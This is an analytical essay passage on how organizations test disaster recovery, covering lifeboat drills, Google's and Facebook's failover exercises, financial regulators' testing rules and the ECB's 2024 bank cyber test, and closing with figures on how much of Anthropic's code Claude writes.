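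The planners regarded this as a test of the non-nuclear part of the plant. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* explains that the test team therefore did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor's safety, and the operators received no warning of the nuclear danger. The plan also called for shutting off the emergency cooling system. A Soviet report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that the rules did not forbid such a test on a running reactor, and that the plant had run similar tests before.

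People still disagree about how far the Chernobyl test was to blame. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised it and later went to prison, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that cancelling the experiment at the last moment would have changed nothing. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also found deficiencies in how the whole Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety.

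The planners classified the test by the equipment they wanted to learn about, so they left out the experts on the equipment they were putting at risk. People planning a recovery drill can make the same mistake on a much smaller scale. The payroll company would make it if it treated a failover as a database matter and didn't tell the staff who send salaries to the bank.

Lifeboat drills have harmed people much more often. *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), counted 12 seafarers killed and 87 injured over ten years, all during training or testing that experienced seafarers were doing or supervising. MAIB puts the deaths at 16% of all lives lost on merchant ships, although its own counts (12 deaths in lifeboat accidents and 73 from other causes) give 14%. Between its founding in 1989 and the review, MAIB received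 no report of a merchant ship using its lifeboats in a real evacuation. Such evacuations do happen elsewhere, as in 1999, when everyone aboard the cruise ship Sun Vista escaped safely in calm conditions in the Malacca Strait.

Seven of the 12 died when the hooks that hold the boat failed. Often a crew had not reset a hook correctly while hoisting the boat after its previous launch, so the hook could open at any time. One drill had thus created a hidden fault that killed people in the next. Engineers create a similar fault, and leave their company worse off, when they stop copying data for a failover drill and forget to restart it.

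*Lifeboat Drills*, from CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, reports that most accidents occur while crews are recovering the boat, which nobody has to do after abandoning a sinking ship. In 2001, the crew of the Nicolai Maersk were putting a lifeboat back after a drill when the winch motor kept cutting out. TAIC's *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001* describes how they operated the motor by hand in a way that bypassed its safety switches, and one person died.

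Worldwide data on lifeboat accidents are poor. InterManager, an association of ship managers, has collected 538 incidents involving lifeboats and rescue craft since 1980, including 50 near misses. Only 19% appear in the International Maritime Organization (IMO) database, according to IBJ's *Accidents on ships under scrutiny as InterManager submits statistics to IMO* (2024). InterManager's death counts also differ between publications. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Prepared for the worst* gives 419 deaths since 1981, while Seatrade Maritime's *What's going wrong with lifeboats?* gives 117.

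Szymanski, the head of InterManager, reports in *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously* that most lifeboat accidents happen in compulsory drills and that many crews are now reluctant to hold them. In a survey by OCIMF, an oil companies' shipping forum, none of the reported incidents happened in a real emergency. Ships hold many drills and seldom have to be abandoned, so these findings don't mean that drills are more dangerous than emergencies.

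Regulators responded by making the drill less complete. According to Szymanski, crews must still launch each lifeboat every three months and manoeuvre it in the water, but in 2009 the IMO's safety committee agreed that they need not be aboard during the launch unless the master thinks it necessary. The drill still shows whether the boat reaches the water, without endangering anyone if a hook fails, but no longer shows how well the crew cope with being lowered in it. MAIB noted that masters also choose calm weather for drills, with good reason, so nobody knows how the equipment and crews would perform in a storm.

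The harm from testing computer systems has mostly been financial. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), an account of Google's yearly disaster tests, acknowledges that they have caused accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue. Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook engineers moved traffic out of a data centre and then brought it back in the wrong order. Web traffic returned 55 minutes into the test, but a service it depended on didn't return until minute 375. For the more than five hours in between, errors rose and fell with the traffic. Such cases make caution reasonable, but they don't justify avoiding every realistic test.

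### Who pays for a test

Suppose the payroll company loses a site once in twenty years, and there is a 40% chance that its recovery is broken. A full test would catch 95% of the possible faults. The chance that the test prevents a failed recovery in the coming year is:

0.05 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.019

The test therefore pays for itself within a year only if a failed recovery would cost at least 53 times as much as the test. If the repairs lasted five years and no new faults arose, the figure would be about 12. A failed recovery might easily be that expensive for a company that would lose most of its customers after a failed month-end run, but it might not be for one whose customers could wait a week.

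The manager who has to approve the test faces a different calculation. If it takes payroll down on a working day, everyone knows whose idea it was. If she never orders one and leaves after three years, the chance that a disaster exposes the broken recovery while she is there is:

(1 − 0.95³) × 0.40 ≈ 0.06

About 94 in 100 managers who skipped the test would leave with a clean record. They don't have to be cynical to skip it, because most of them will never see evidence that they were wrong. Neither calculation includes the employees who would be paid late, which is one argument for requiring some firms by law to test.

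A test also creates work, because once someone writes a fault down, the company has to fix it or explain why it didn't. A manager who expects faults and has no budget to repair them has a reason to postpone the test. Security Magazine's *Only 54% of organizations have a company-wide disaster recovery plan in place* (2021) reports that iland, which sold recovery services, surveyed 150 decision-makers at US companies. Nobody described their test as even moderately successful. The share reporting each of the five listed problems was either 67% or 50%, which suggests that very few people answered that question.

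An easier test may also satisfy the auditor. In *Your plan for the next system outage may be built on wishful thinking*, Joseph Ruck of the security company Gambit says that companies have to assure auditors that they can recover, and that these assurances usually come from a meeting between people who want to say the plan works. Gambit sells products in this field, and the article gives no example of an audit that accepted such an assurance. Some auditors look further. Auditors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs counted the systems without a completed test, and auditors in South Korea found backups in the same room as the originals.

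### Ritual or economy

Sociologists have offered a more troubling explanation, that a plan or check can serve its purpose by reassuring people, even if it doesn't work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that the planners had little or no useful experience of, including very large oil spills and nuclear war. Planners make these plans believable by likening the disaster to something familiar. They treat a huge spill at sea, for example, as a bigger version of the small spills that crews clean up in harbour. The plan then reassures regulators, the public and often the organization's own staff that the danger is under control, and in Clarke's account this can happen without anyone lying.

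Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can seldom inspect everything an organization does, so they check its controls instead, for example whether it has a procedure and whether the right person signed it. Organizations then put effort into producing things that auditors can check. If the same happens with recovery drills, organizations would produce a dated report, an attendance list and a column of completed actions. They would also have a reason to avoid a surprise failover, which might spoil a record that everyone already accepts.

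The rival explanation is that partial testing is a sensible economy. In Voice of the DBA's *Expect the Unexpected with DiRT* (2019), a database specialist recalls regular disaster tests at a few companies, often on systems that nobody expected to take over real work, and calls this "Arguably not a good test, but better than nothing." If a weekly trial restore found a third of the payroll company's likely faults for a hundredth of the cost of a full failover, the company would be foolish to refuse it just because the failover would find more.

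Both explanations predict many partial drills, so counting partial drills can't decide between them. They differ on what happens around the drill:

| What to look at | If partial testing is an economy | If it is a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic test becomes much cheaper | The company runs more of them | Little changes |
| The drill leaves something out | The report says so, and managers promise less | The report says "passed" |
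| The drill exposes a fault | Staff repair it and repeat the step | Someone marks the action complete |
| Timing | Drills follow major changes to systems | Drills come just before audits |

The lifeboat rules fit the left-hand column, because regulators weighed a known danger and openly removed part of the drill. TSB's untested second data centre fits neither column neatly, because the bank's supplier had a practical reason for leaving it untested, but the board seems not to have heard about it.

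Some organizations probably skip tests out of neglect, rather than to save money or because they treat testing as a ritual. Restoring a sample of files costs little, yet 72% of Keepit's smaller customers restored nothing through its service in a year. A company that wanted a ritual would at least have produced a record. At GitLab, nobody tested the database dumps because nobody was responsible for them. Making someone responsible may be enough to end this kind of neglect.

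Organizations may avoid full-scale tests mainly because of the cost, or mainly because managers want reassurance. A researcher could begin to find out which by comparing the dates of drills at a few dozen firms with the dates of their audits and major upgrades. Cheaper tools should lead to better tests if cost is the main obstacle, but they will only make the reassuring tests cheaper if managers mainly want reassurance.

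### Google's yearly disaster tests

Google engineers started the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012 it was a company-wide event that lasted several days and involved hundreds of staff. Teams shut down live systems and kept key experts and managers from helping.

The first tests were far milder. Krishnan writes that each team responsible for a major public service had to write a test that was safe and caused no disruption. The organizers knew that some of these tests weren't very useful, but the tests got teams used to taking part. Later the organizers switched off the main servers that held Google's source code, and found that several important functions had no copy elsewhere. Once teams had fixed this, the organizers moved on to an imaginary earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

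To simulate the earthquake near the headquarters, they took down a nearby data centre and disconnected the headquarters itself. Some teams had tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their desktop computers, but the disconnection cut those off too. The loss of the data centre also broke the login system in ways few people expected, locking most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

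The drill exposed faults that a test of machines alone would have missed. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but the drill also affected the system for redirecting alerts to them. Engineers moved a program for approving internal requests to another site, but all the important approvers, and the people who could have appointed others, were in Mountain View.

Another test simulated a long power cut, during which a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel without approval from headquarters. The staff didn't know where to find Google's written procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

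Repeating a drill could show progress and reveal the next problem. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the correct conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organizers discovered that the call could hold only 40.

Google limits the damage its tests can do. Experts from different teams review each test beforehand, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. Teams can first try a new test in an isolated copy of the live system, though Krishnan warns that the copy may be configured differently. During the event, a central group of engineers watches all the tests and can reverse any that goes wrong.

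Google also exempts services that can't survive a given test, since causing an outage would teach nobody anything new. It counts exempted services as having failed, so a service can pass only by going through the test.

Krishnan believes that the yearly event should concentrate on complicated failures involving several teams, and that engineers should practise moving single services, such as the one that checks logins, to their standbys throughout the year. If one such service failed to move, it could block the recovery of a whole data centre.

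Google has deliberately caused outages of Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on different machines coordinate their work, because it was too reliable. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google, explains that Chubby's worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers built other services as though it never would. If a quarter passes without enough real failures, its operators now take it down briefly. Any service that can't cope without Chubby then breaks when staff are ready to restore it.

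### Facebook's weekly tests

A yearly event is too infrequent for systems that change every week. Facebook, now Meta, found that its recovery tools stopped working between incidents because the software around them had changed. So by 2018 it was running several "drain tests" a week, using Maelstrom, its traffic-draining system, to move all live traffic out of a healthy data centre. It ran the harsher storm drills four times a year.

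The first drain tests took more than ten hours and caused problems for users, even though they involved only Facebook's web servers, which are among the easiest systems to move. After a year the engineers added photo sharing and messaging. Several years later Maelstrom was moving hundreds of services automatically and could drain all user traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes.

Maelstrom works through a runbook, a list of tasks with rules about their order. It checks that the service is healthy before each task and that the task has worked afterwards. Traffic usually drains to other data centres in steps, perhaps a fifth at a time, with a pause to see whether they are handling the load. If a check fails, the drain stops until an engineer intervenes. Maelstrom also alerts engineers if a task runs unusually long compared with earlier tests. Veeraraghavan and colleagues report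 such a stall only once in several dozen tests.

These stopping conditions are set in advance, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether a rising error rate is bad enough to end the test. The payroll company could adopt the same rule with much simpler equipment, for example by moving ten employers to the western site first and returning them if more than 1% of logins failed.

Facebook picks whichever data centre has gone longest without a test, and varies the hour so that some tests fall at peak times. It uses the same runbooks in tests and real emergencies, so a passed test is much better evidence than one that followed a special drill procedure. In an emergency, however, operators may skip some checks to save time, and the tests provide less evidence of how that would go.

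Facebook had used Maelstrom in more than 100 real incidents by 2018. In one, a data centre lost over 85% of its connection to the company's network when cables were cut. Engineers moved most of the user traffic away in about 17 minutes and everything else in about an hour and a half. In another, a faulty setting crashed part of the search system in one data centre. Engineers moved the traffic away in seven minutes, while finding the cause took 20.

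These results come from the engineers who built the system, and nobody can rerun the incidents without it. They are still stronger evidence than a clean record of drills, because they show the same procedure working in real incidents. The results apply only to failures that leave most data centres healthy. The engineers warned that if traffic is causing the failure, moving it spreads the damage. In 2021, Facebook lost the network between all its data centres at once.

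Facebook also needed to practice bringing systems back into service. To catch up after one network fault, a storage system copied data at more than ten times its normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. Facebook has since limited how much of the network each service may use.

Netflix also tests at full scale. It rents computers from Amazon in several regions, and in exercises called Chaos Kong its engineers move all users out of one region. When Amazon had a serious fault in one region in September 2015, Netflix reported in *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) that it suffered only a brief disruption, and credited the exercises. Netflix's *Project Nimble* (2018) reports that the company had cut the time to leave a region from about 50 minutes to about eight.

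Much of this evidence is old. Meta has since gone further by cutting the power to whole regions without preparation, but few other organizations seem to have followed. In Forrester's 2026 report, a limited number of respondents had adopted practices such as chaos engineering, the deliberate causing of faults in a running system to see how it responds. Respondents that used these practices tended to test more often and feel better prepared. Forrester adds that many organizations still fail over one component at a time, although a real disaster can disable a whole data centre.

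### Many similar sites

Size helps these companies in a way that smaller organizations can't easily copy. If a service runs on n equal sites and one stops, each of the others has to take on this much extra work:

extra load = 1 / (n − 1)

Shutting down one of two sites doubles the load on the other, while shutting down one of eleven adds 10% to the load on each of the remaining ten. A company with eleven sites can therefore run a full drill with modest spare capacity, but the payroll company has to keep a second site able to do all the work of the first.

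Large companies also lose data centres more often. Facebook had a handful of incidents a year that temporarily took out one or more. By the earlier calculation, if a company is almost certain to lose a site within the year, a full test pays for itself when a failed recovery would cost about three times as much as the test, compared with 53 times at the payroll company. Full tests are therefore much better value for Facebook, so its frequent testing doesn't prove that its managers are braver or more honest than a payroll company's.

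The difficulty and risk of a full-scale test also depend on the kind of work. Even within Facebook, web traffic took ten minutes to move, while a messaging service took over an hour because users had open connections to particular machines. If a web page fails to load during a drill, the user usually tries again, but a bank that retries a payment may send it twice and not get the money back. Other banks also have to be ready for the switch. A hospital may have only one laboratory system, and doctors who can't see a blood test can't always wait for the drill to end.

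Organizations that avoid full-scale tests can still begin as Google did, with small, safe tests. A bank could run a minor service from its standby site for a week and then bring it back. A hospital could ask one ward, with extra staff, to practise working on paper while the records system is off for planned maintenance. Neither drill would show that the whole organization could recover, but each could reveal a missing password or an empty box of forms before anyone's wages or treatment depended on them.

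## Rules that require realistic recovery tests in finance

Banks and exchanges can't always start with an easy test, because financial regulators set minimum tests. One reason for these minimums is that other firms share the benefit. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes protection against cyberattacks as partly a public good. Each bank pays the full cost of its own protection, but some of the benefit goes to other banks that an attack might otherwise have reached. A bank that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to spend too little on protection.

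The main rules target different shortcuts. A firm can comply with most of them and still learn little about whether it could recover.

### What each rule demands

In the United States, Rule 1004 of Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) deals with users who aren't ready to use an exchange's backup systems, as some brokers apparently weren't when Hurricane Sandy approached New York. Each exchange must decide which members it would need, at a minimum, to keep a fair and orderly market running on those systems. It must require those members to join "scheduled functional and performance testing" at least once every 12 months, and it must coordinate the tests with the rest of the industry (eCFR, *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*, as of 12 August 2026). Under Rule 1001, also published by eCFR, plans must be reasonably designed to resume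 trading by the next business day and critical systems within two hours after a wide-scale disruption.

Each April, FINRA notifies the brokers it has designated to take part in business continuity and disaster recovery tests, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Consolidates Criteria for Participation in BC/DR Testing*. The trade association SIFMA organizes a joint industry test in which firms send test transactions for shares, options, bonds, payments and settlement, according to Markets Media's *SIFMA successful completion of industry business continuity test*. The test is good evidence that brokers can reach the backup sites, but everyone knows the date and no customer's money depends on the result.

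The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. Article 11(6), in a copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. The rest of the paragraph, in myctrl.tools' *Article 11.6 (end)*, requires test plans to include cyberattacks and switchovers from main to standby systems.

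Article 25(2) of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 25*, calls for severe but plausible scenarios, tests of outside suppliers' services where applicable, and tests that challenge the assumptions behind the plan. If a bank left its login system running during a drill because everyone assumed it would survive, the drill would not meet that last requirement. Article 40 addresses skipped restores by requiring smaller firms under a simplified regime to test their backup and restore procedures at least once a year, according to Advisera's *Article 40*.

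DORA's Articles 26 and 27 cover threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers. McCaul (2024), of the ECB, says the tests must take place at least once every three years. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, says in its publication *DORA* that significant firms must undergo them and that some take place on live systems. The tests show whether attackers can get in and whether staff notice them. But if staff stop the attackers early, nobody has to restore anything, so a bank can do very well without showing that it could recover.

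Two other sets of rules specify a result and leave more of the method to the firm. The international Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures cover payment systems, clearing houses and similar bodies. Under Principle 17, on operational risk, these bodies should have plans to restore critical systems within two hours of a disruption. The principles are not directly binding, but national regulators build them into their own rules, as IFSCA, the regulator of India's international finance zones, did in its *Guidelines for Business Continuity Plan (BCP) and Disaster Recovery (DR)* (2022). In the UK, firms must set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they consider tolerable, for each important service. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios.

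India's rules go furthest against scripted drills. SEBI's current draft, the *Circular for Market Infrastructure Institutions on common Information Technology related provisions* (June 2026), would require an exchange to trade live from its recovery site for at least one day every six months, with no announcement before the 45 minutes' notice (paragraph 2.1.2.2). Its brokers should not have to change any settings when it switches to that site.

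Paragraph 2.1.3.7 also requires scheduled live sessions on at least two consecutive days every six months, excluding weekends and holidays. The exchange must hold quarterly drills but may skip them in quarters with live sessions. Each drill must last a full trading day, and staff from the primary site may not help. This condition tests whether the recovery site depends on experts who work elsewhere.

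The draft also gives managers 30 minutes after a critical system fails to declare a disaster. They then have 45 minutes to restore operations. SEBI counts the recovery time objective from the declaration, so without the first limit an exchange could delay for hours and still meet the objective. The 45-minute limit dates from 2021 and followed the long halt at the Indian exchange NSE that February, according to Money9's *Sebi asks exchanges to restart operations within 45 minutes of technical glitch*.

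Most of this is not new. The draft's footnotes trace the recovery rules to circulars of March 2021 and September 2024, and SEBI's *Consultation paper on draft circular for trading software and technology* presents the revision as a way to simplify the rules and reduce compliance costs. The public could comment until 13 July 2026, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Proposes Unified IT Compliance Framework for MIIs* (2026).

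### Complying in form only

A firm that wanted a pass more than it wanted information could find a way through each of these rules.

| Rule | Shortcut it targets | How a firm could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 1004 | Leaving out the users | Designated brokers send a few test orders on a date they have known for months |
| Principle 17 | Planning for a slow recovery | The plan promises two hours, but drills start the clock at the order to switch |
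| DORA Article 11(6) | Never using the standby | Staff switch over one quiet system and talk through the rest |
| DORA Article 26 | Testing only a copy of the live systems | Staff catch the attackers, and the restore procedure stays untried |
| UK impact tolerances | Testing parts but not the whole service | The firm sets a generous tolerance, or picks a scenario that spares its login system |
| India, paragraph 2.1.2.2 | Long notice | Brokers get 45 minutes' notice, but managers chose the date and the staff weeks earlier |
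| India, paragraph 2.1.3.7 | Testing on a day without normal business | Staff move everything overnight while both sites are healthy |

The draft Indian rule on unannounced trading is open to the shortcut in the table because it doesn't specify who must be kept unaware. Another paragraph of the draft requires the exchange to draw up a timetable of every recovery step before each drill, with planned times and the people responsible at both sites. This script of sorts makes surprise harder, but it also gives the exchange a prediction to compare with the result.

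Supervisors can catch some of these evasions by looking at what a test left out. McCaul lists checks on the scope of each penetration test and follow-up of its findings. SEBI's draft requires exchanges to send SEBI the results of each drill within a month, and requires their auditor to check each year whether they could move to the recovery site without advance notice.

A score can hide the same omissions. In August 2026 SEBI introduced an index of each exchange's IT resilience. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Introduces IT Resilience Index Framework for MIIs*, business continuity counts for 10% of the index, while availability and security count for 20% each. If the component scores are simply added, an exchange that had never tried its recovery site could score 90 out of 100, as long as nothing went wrong that year.

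Regulators themselves sometimes rely on discussion-based drills. On 28 October 2025, a month after the fire in Daejeon, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission led a disaster drill for the financial sector. The scenario was a fire at KOSCOM, a company that runs computer systems for the securities industry, followed by possible panic selling. FSC (2025) describes what amounted to a tabletop exercise, in which participants reviewed response plans and each institution's preparedness. It mentions no switch to standby systems.

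### Two Saturdays in India

On Saturday 2 March 2024, NSE and its rival BSE moved real trading to their recovery sites partway through the day. The broker Zerodha sent its customers the timetable in *Live trading session on Saturday, March 02, 2024* (2024):

| Time | Planned activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:08 | Brokers enter orders before the opening |
| 9:15–10:00 | Live trading from the primary site |
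| 10:00–11:15 | Break |
| 11:15–11:23 | Brokers enter orders for the second session |
| 11:30–12:30 | Live trading from the recovery site |
| 12:40–12:50 | Closing session |

Unlike the American industry test, this event involved real trades. Brokers had to reach the recovery site, and customers had to be able to buy and sell there. The site presumably also needed a correct record of that morning's trades. A failure in any of these would have been public and embarrassing.

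The exchanges also limited what could go wrong by capping share price moves at 5%, and shares that already had a limit of 2% or less kept it, according to Upstox's *NSE, BSE special LIVE trading sessions on 2nd March*. Business Today's *NSE to hold special session on March 2* (2024) reports that NSE had originally planned the session for 20 January and had held similar ones in 2016 and 2017. The new date was public by 14 February, so brokers had at least 17 days to prepare.

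The exchanges repeated the exercise on Saturday 18 May with the same hours and price limits. Udayavani reports that the session followed discussions with SEBI and its technical advisers. Zerodha told customers about it ten days ahead, in *Live trading session on Saturday, May 18, 2024* (2024).

With so much notice, nobody had to detect a failure, diagnose it or decide to switch. The first orders at the recovery site came 75 minutes after the first session ended, which happens to be the longest delay in SEBI's draft (30 minutes to declare a disaster and 45 to recover). In a real failure, managers would spend part of that time working out what had happened, but in March 2024 the engineers could use all of it for the move. The break also gave data time to catch up, so the session couldn't reveal a gap like the one reported at NSE's recovery site in 2021.

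Clearing was another gap. Share.Market told customers that the services of both exchanges' clearing houses, which guarantee trades until they settle, would be unavailable from 10:00 to 14:00, which covered the whole session at the recovery site. The clearing houses may have withdrawn only some services, such as handling brokers' collateral, because trading without any risk checks would hardly be safe. But the 2021 outage may have started at NSE's clearing house, so this part of the system particularly needed a test.

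The organizers also kept the session apart from ordinary settlement. According to Angel One's *A special trading session to be held on Saturday, March 2*, that Saturday was a settlement holiday, so investors who had bought shares on Friday received them on Monday. They also could not use money from Friday's derivatives trades during the session. The separation protected investors if something went wrong, but it meant the recovery site didn't have to handle trading and the normal settlement of earlier trades at the same time.

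The recovery site probably carried a light load too. Trading there lasted one hour on a Saturday, about 16% of the Indian share market's normal day, which runs from 9:15 to 15:30. A 5% price limit made the surge of orders that comes with a crash unlikely. The exchanges then had the rest of the weekend to return to their primary sites.

These sessions would not satisfy either of the live trading requirements in SEBI's draft, since one calls for 45 minutes' notice and the other for normal working days. They were stricter in one respect, because the exchanges moved in the middle of the day with real orders, while the draft requires a midday move only in mock trading. Observers could have learned a lot about whether Indian brokers could follow their exchange to another site, but very little about how long a surprise failure would last.

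### The ECB's test of 109 banks

In 2024 the ECB tested how banks would recover from a cyberattack that got past every preventive measure and badly damaged the databases of their core systems. ECB (2024) reports that all 109 participating banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors also visited 28 of them, which had to perform an actual recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked.

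The questionnaire had 395 items, according to Abidi and colleagues, and most banks' results rested on their own written answers. Twenty-eight banks, about a quarter of the total, had to restore critical systems from backups, and so rehearsed the step that matters most after an attack. The rest described how they would do it.

The ECB chose those 28 partly for their importance to the financial system and included all the euro area's largest global banks. Such banks may have better technology than smaller ones, or older and more tangled systems that are harder to restore. Either way, their results are a poor guide to the other 81.

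The banks also had plenty of warning. The ECB first mentioned the test in an interview on 9 March 2023, shared an outline of the scenario that July, and told each bank in November whether it would have to do the harder version. The test began on 3 January 2024, so a bank could spend ten months improving its backups, and the 28 knew more than a month before the start that they would have to restore something.

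Giving banks time to prepare for a test can help a supervisor who wants them to improve. A bank that replaced unreadable backups in the autumn of 2023 became safer, whatever its reason. But the results describe banks that had prepared for an examination, and an unannounced test in March 2023 might have produced worse results.

The ECB published its findings only in general terms. It concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It expected banks to plan for a wide enough range of attacks, to be able to meet their own recovery objectives, and to assess their dependence on critical suppliers properly. Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) adds that the ECB told banks to strengthen their backup arrangements.

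These points suggest that some banks had planned for too few scenarios or could not recover as fast as they had promised. The summary doesn't include the number of such banks, or how many of the 28 restored their systems on time. The ECB did not set a pass mark. It gave each bank its results privately and used them in its yearly assessment.

A public list of banks that can't restore their data would help attackers, which is a reason to keep the results secret. The ECB could have reduced that risk by publishing only aggregate figures, such as the median restore time among the 28 banks and the share that met their own objectives. Other banks could then have compared themselves with a measured result.

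### Cost, danger and the regulators' answers

Firms object that realistic tests are expensive and can harm the customers the tests are supposed to protect. Regulators have mostly responded by narrowing the tests or easing the paperwork requirements.

SEBI's consultation paper records a complaint from exchanges that it wasn't feasible for every user account approved for automated trading to take part in mock sessions. SEBI proposed requiring every trading program and its servers to take part instead. This change looks sensible, because the programs are what might go wrong at the recovery site, and several accounts may run the same program.

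SEBI also proposed a riskier concession, which would let the same auditor carry out three successive years of audits. Exchanges had complained that changing auditors every year and a half was cumbersome, and that qualified auditors without a conflict of interest were hard to find. An auditor who stays longer will understand the systems better, but may also come to accept the same omission every year. SEBI kept the live trading sessions in the draft, so exchanges would have less administrative work but would still have to use their recovery sites.

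European rules don't require microenterprises to include switchovers in their test plans. Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* defines microenterprises as firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, but excludes trading venues and some other market bodies, however small. An exchange's size is a poor measure of the harm it could do, because even a tiny one can stop a whole market.

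The objection that live tests are dangerous is harder to answer, because much of their value comes from the possibility that something real could break. India's price limits and separate settlement are one solution. SEBI's draft also requires exchanges to test new software in a separate copy of the live systems, to avoid disruption, but to test their recovery sites with live trading. This distinction makes sense because an exchange can keep new software away from customers until it works, but customers will depend on the recovery site the first time the primary site fails, whether or not anyone has tested it.

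Regulators can also penalize outages directly. SEBI's draft sets limits on downtime, and an exchange that exceeds them automatically pays into a fund for investors or for settlement guarantees. A well-presented drill report doesn't reduce that payment. But the penalty comes only after investors have suffered an outage and, like punishing managers for waiting, could encourage a hasty switch.

The European banks' trade association, the EBF, welcomed what banks had learned from the ECB's exercise and raised no objection to it in *Stress test reaffirms the need for close cooperation between banks and supervisors* (2024). The ECB had made this easier by promising that the results would not affect its guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold. Banks might have been less welcoming if a failed restore could have increased that amount.

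### Effects on spending and on outages

The best evidence that supervision changes behaviour comes from Abidi and colleagues, who had access to confidential ECB data. They used figures from 2020 and 2021 to estimate each bank's expected cybersecurity spending from its size, risks and other characteristics. They called the half of banks whose spending fell furthest short of this estimate "laggards", and compared the two halves before and after the ECB announced its test in March 2023.

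Average spending rose by about 45% after the announcement, and laggards' spending rose by 81% relative to the other banks'. If the other banks had not changed their budgets, a laggard that used to spend €10 million would have increased its spending to about €18 million. The rise was concentrated among laggards that supervisors questioned most closely during the test.

Some of the catching up might have happened without the ECB's test. Some banks probably counted as laggards because they had spent little for two years, perhaps after a large purchase in 2019, and would have spent more later anyway. In *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues report that the effect was larger when they compared only the top and bottom quarters of banks, and disappeared when they compared the two middle quarters. They see this as a sign that the test led the banks that were furthest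 behind to spend more, but a return to normal spending would produce the same pattern.

DORA is another possible cause, because it had become law two months before the announcement and the banks with the weakest protection had to do the most to comply. However, Abidi and colleagues found no difference in trend between the two groups before 2023, and they checked a range of other explanations. Three of the six researchers work at the ECB, which ran the test. The announcement probably made some banks spend more, though the 81% may overstate how much.

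More spending doesn't necessarily speed up recovery, because a bank can spend the money on keeping attackers out and leave its restore procedure unchanged. The policy brief does report changes that could help with recovery, including a fall of about 41% across the sector in the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life. It also reports that laggards had fewer significant cyber incidents after the test, though Abidi and colleagues acknowledge that banks' incentives to report incidents may have changed over the same period. A count of incidents also doesn't show how long each one lasted.

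There seems to be no study linking any of these rules to shorter outages. India may be the easiest place to attempt one, because SEBI's draft would require an exchange to tell the market about an outage within 15 minutes and post updates every 45 minutes until trading returns to normal. Those notices would show how long each outage lasted. But India has few exchanges and they seldom fail, so a researcher might wait many years for enough cases.

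The ECB could find out sooner whether real restores shorten outages because it supervises more than a hundred banks. Abidi and colleagues decided against comparing the 28 banks that had to restore their systems with the rest, because the ECB had picked them for reasons such as size. Before a future test, the ECB could pair banks of similar size and complexity and randomly choose one from each pair that must perform a real restore. It could then compare how long the two groups' outages lasted over the following years.

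## What AI developers have tested so far

AI developers could also choose at random which of their staff do a job without AI. Anthropic has done this at least once, in an experiment called Project Fetch. It randomly assigned employees to work with or without Claude on getting a robot dog to fetch a ball. The teams had to connect to the dog's sensors, write a program to steer it, track its path and write another program to recognize the ball. This wasn't a reconstitution test, because nobody had to rebuild anything that Anthropic runs. In a follow-up, Anthropic gave some of the same tasks to Claude alone, which didn't test how people work without AI.

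*When AI builds itself* describes no drill in which Anthropic staff restored, rebuilt or ran the company's systems without Claude. The article is about how much Claude speeds up the work, so the company may have held such drills without mentioning them. Its published figures mostly measure how much Claude does, which is only indirect evidence of what people could do alone.

### How much of the work Claude does

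Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026. It considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because other programs, not people, produced some of the rest. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January.

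Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, filed on 26 October, gives a newer figure: Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures. The percentages are all high, but they count different things, so they are a poor guide to how fast Claude's share rose during the year.

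Even if Claude writes a high share of the code, engineers don't necessarily write less than they used to. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by people, and 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the other 160 lines would still be more than she wrote before. But other programs may have produced many of those 160, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. So engineers might be getting more practice than in 2024, or almost none.

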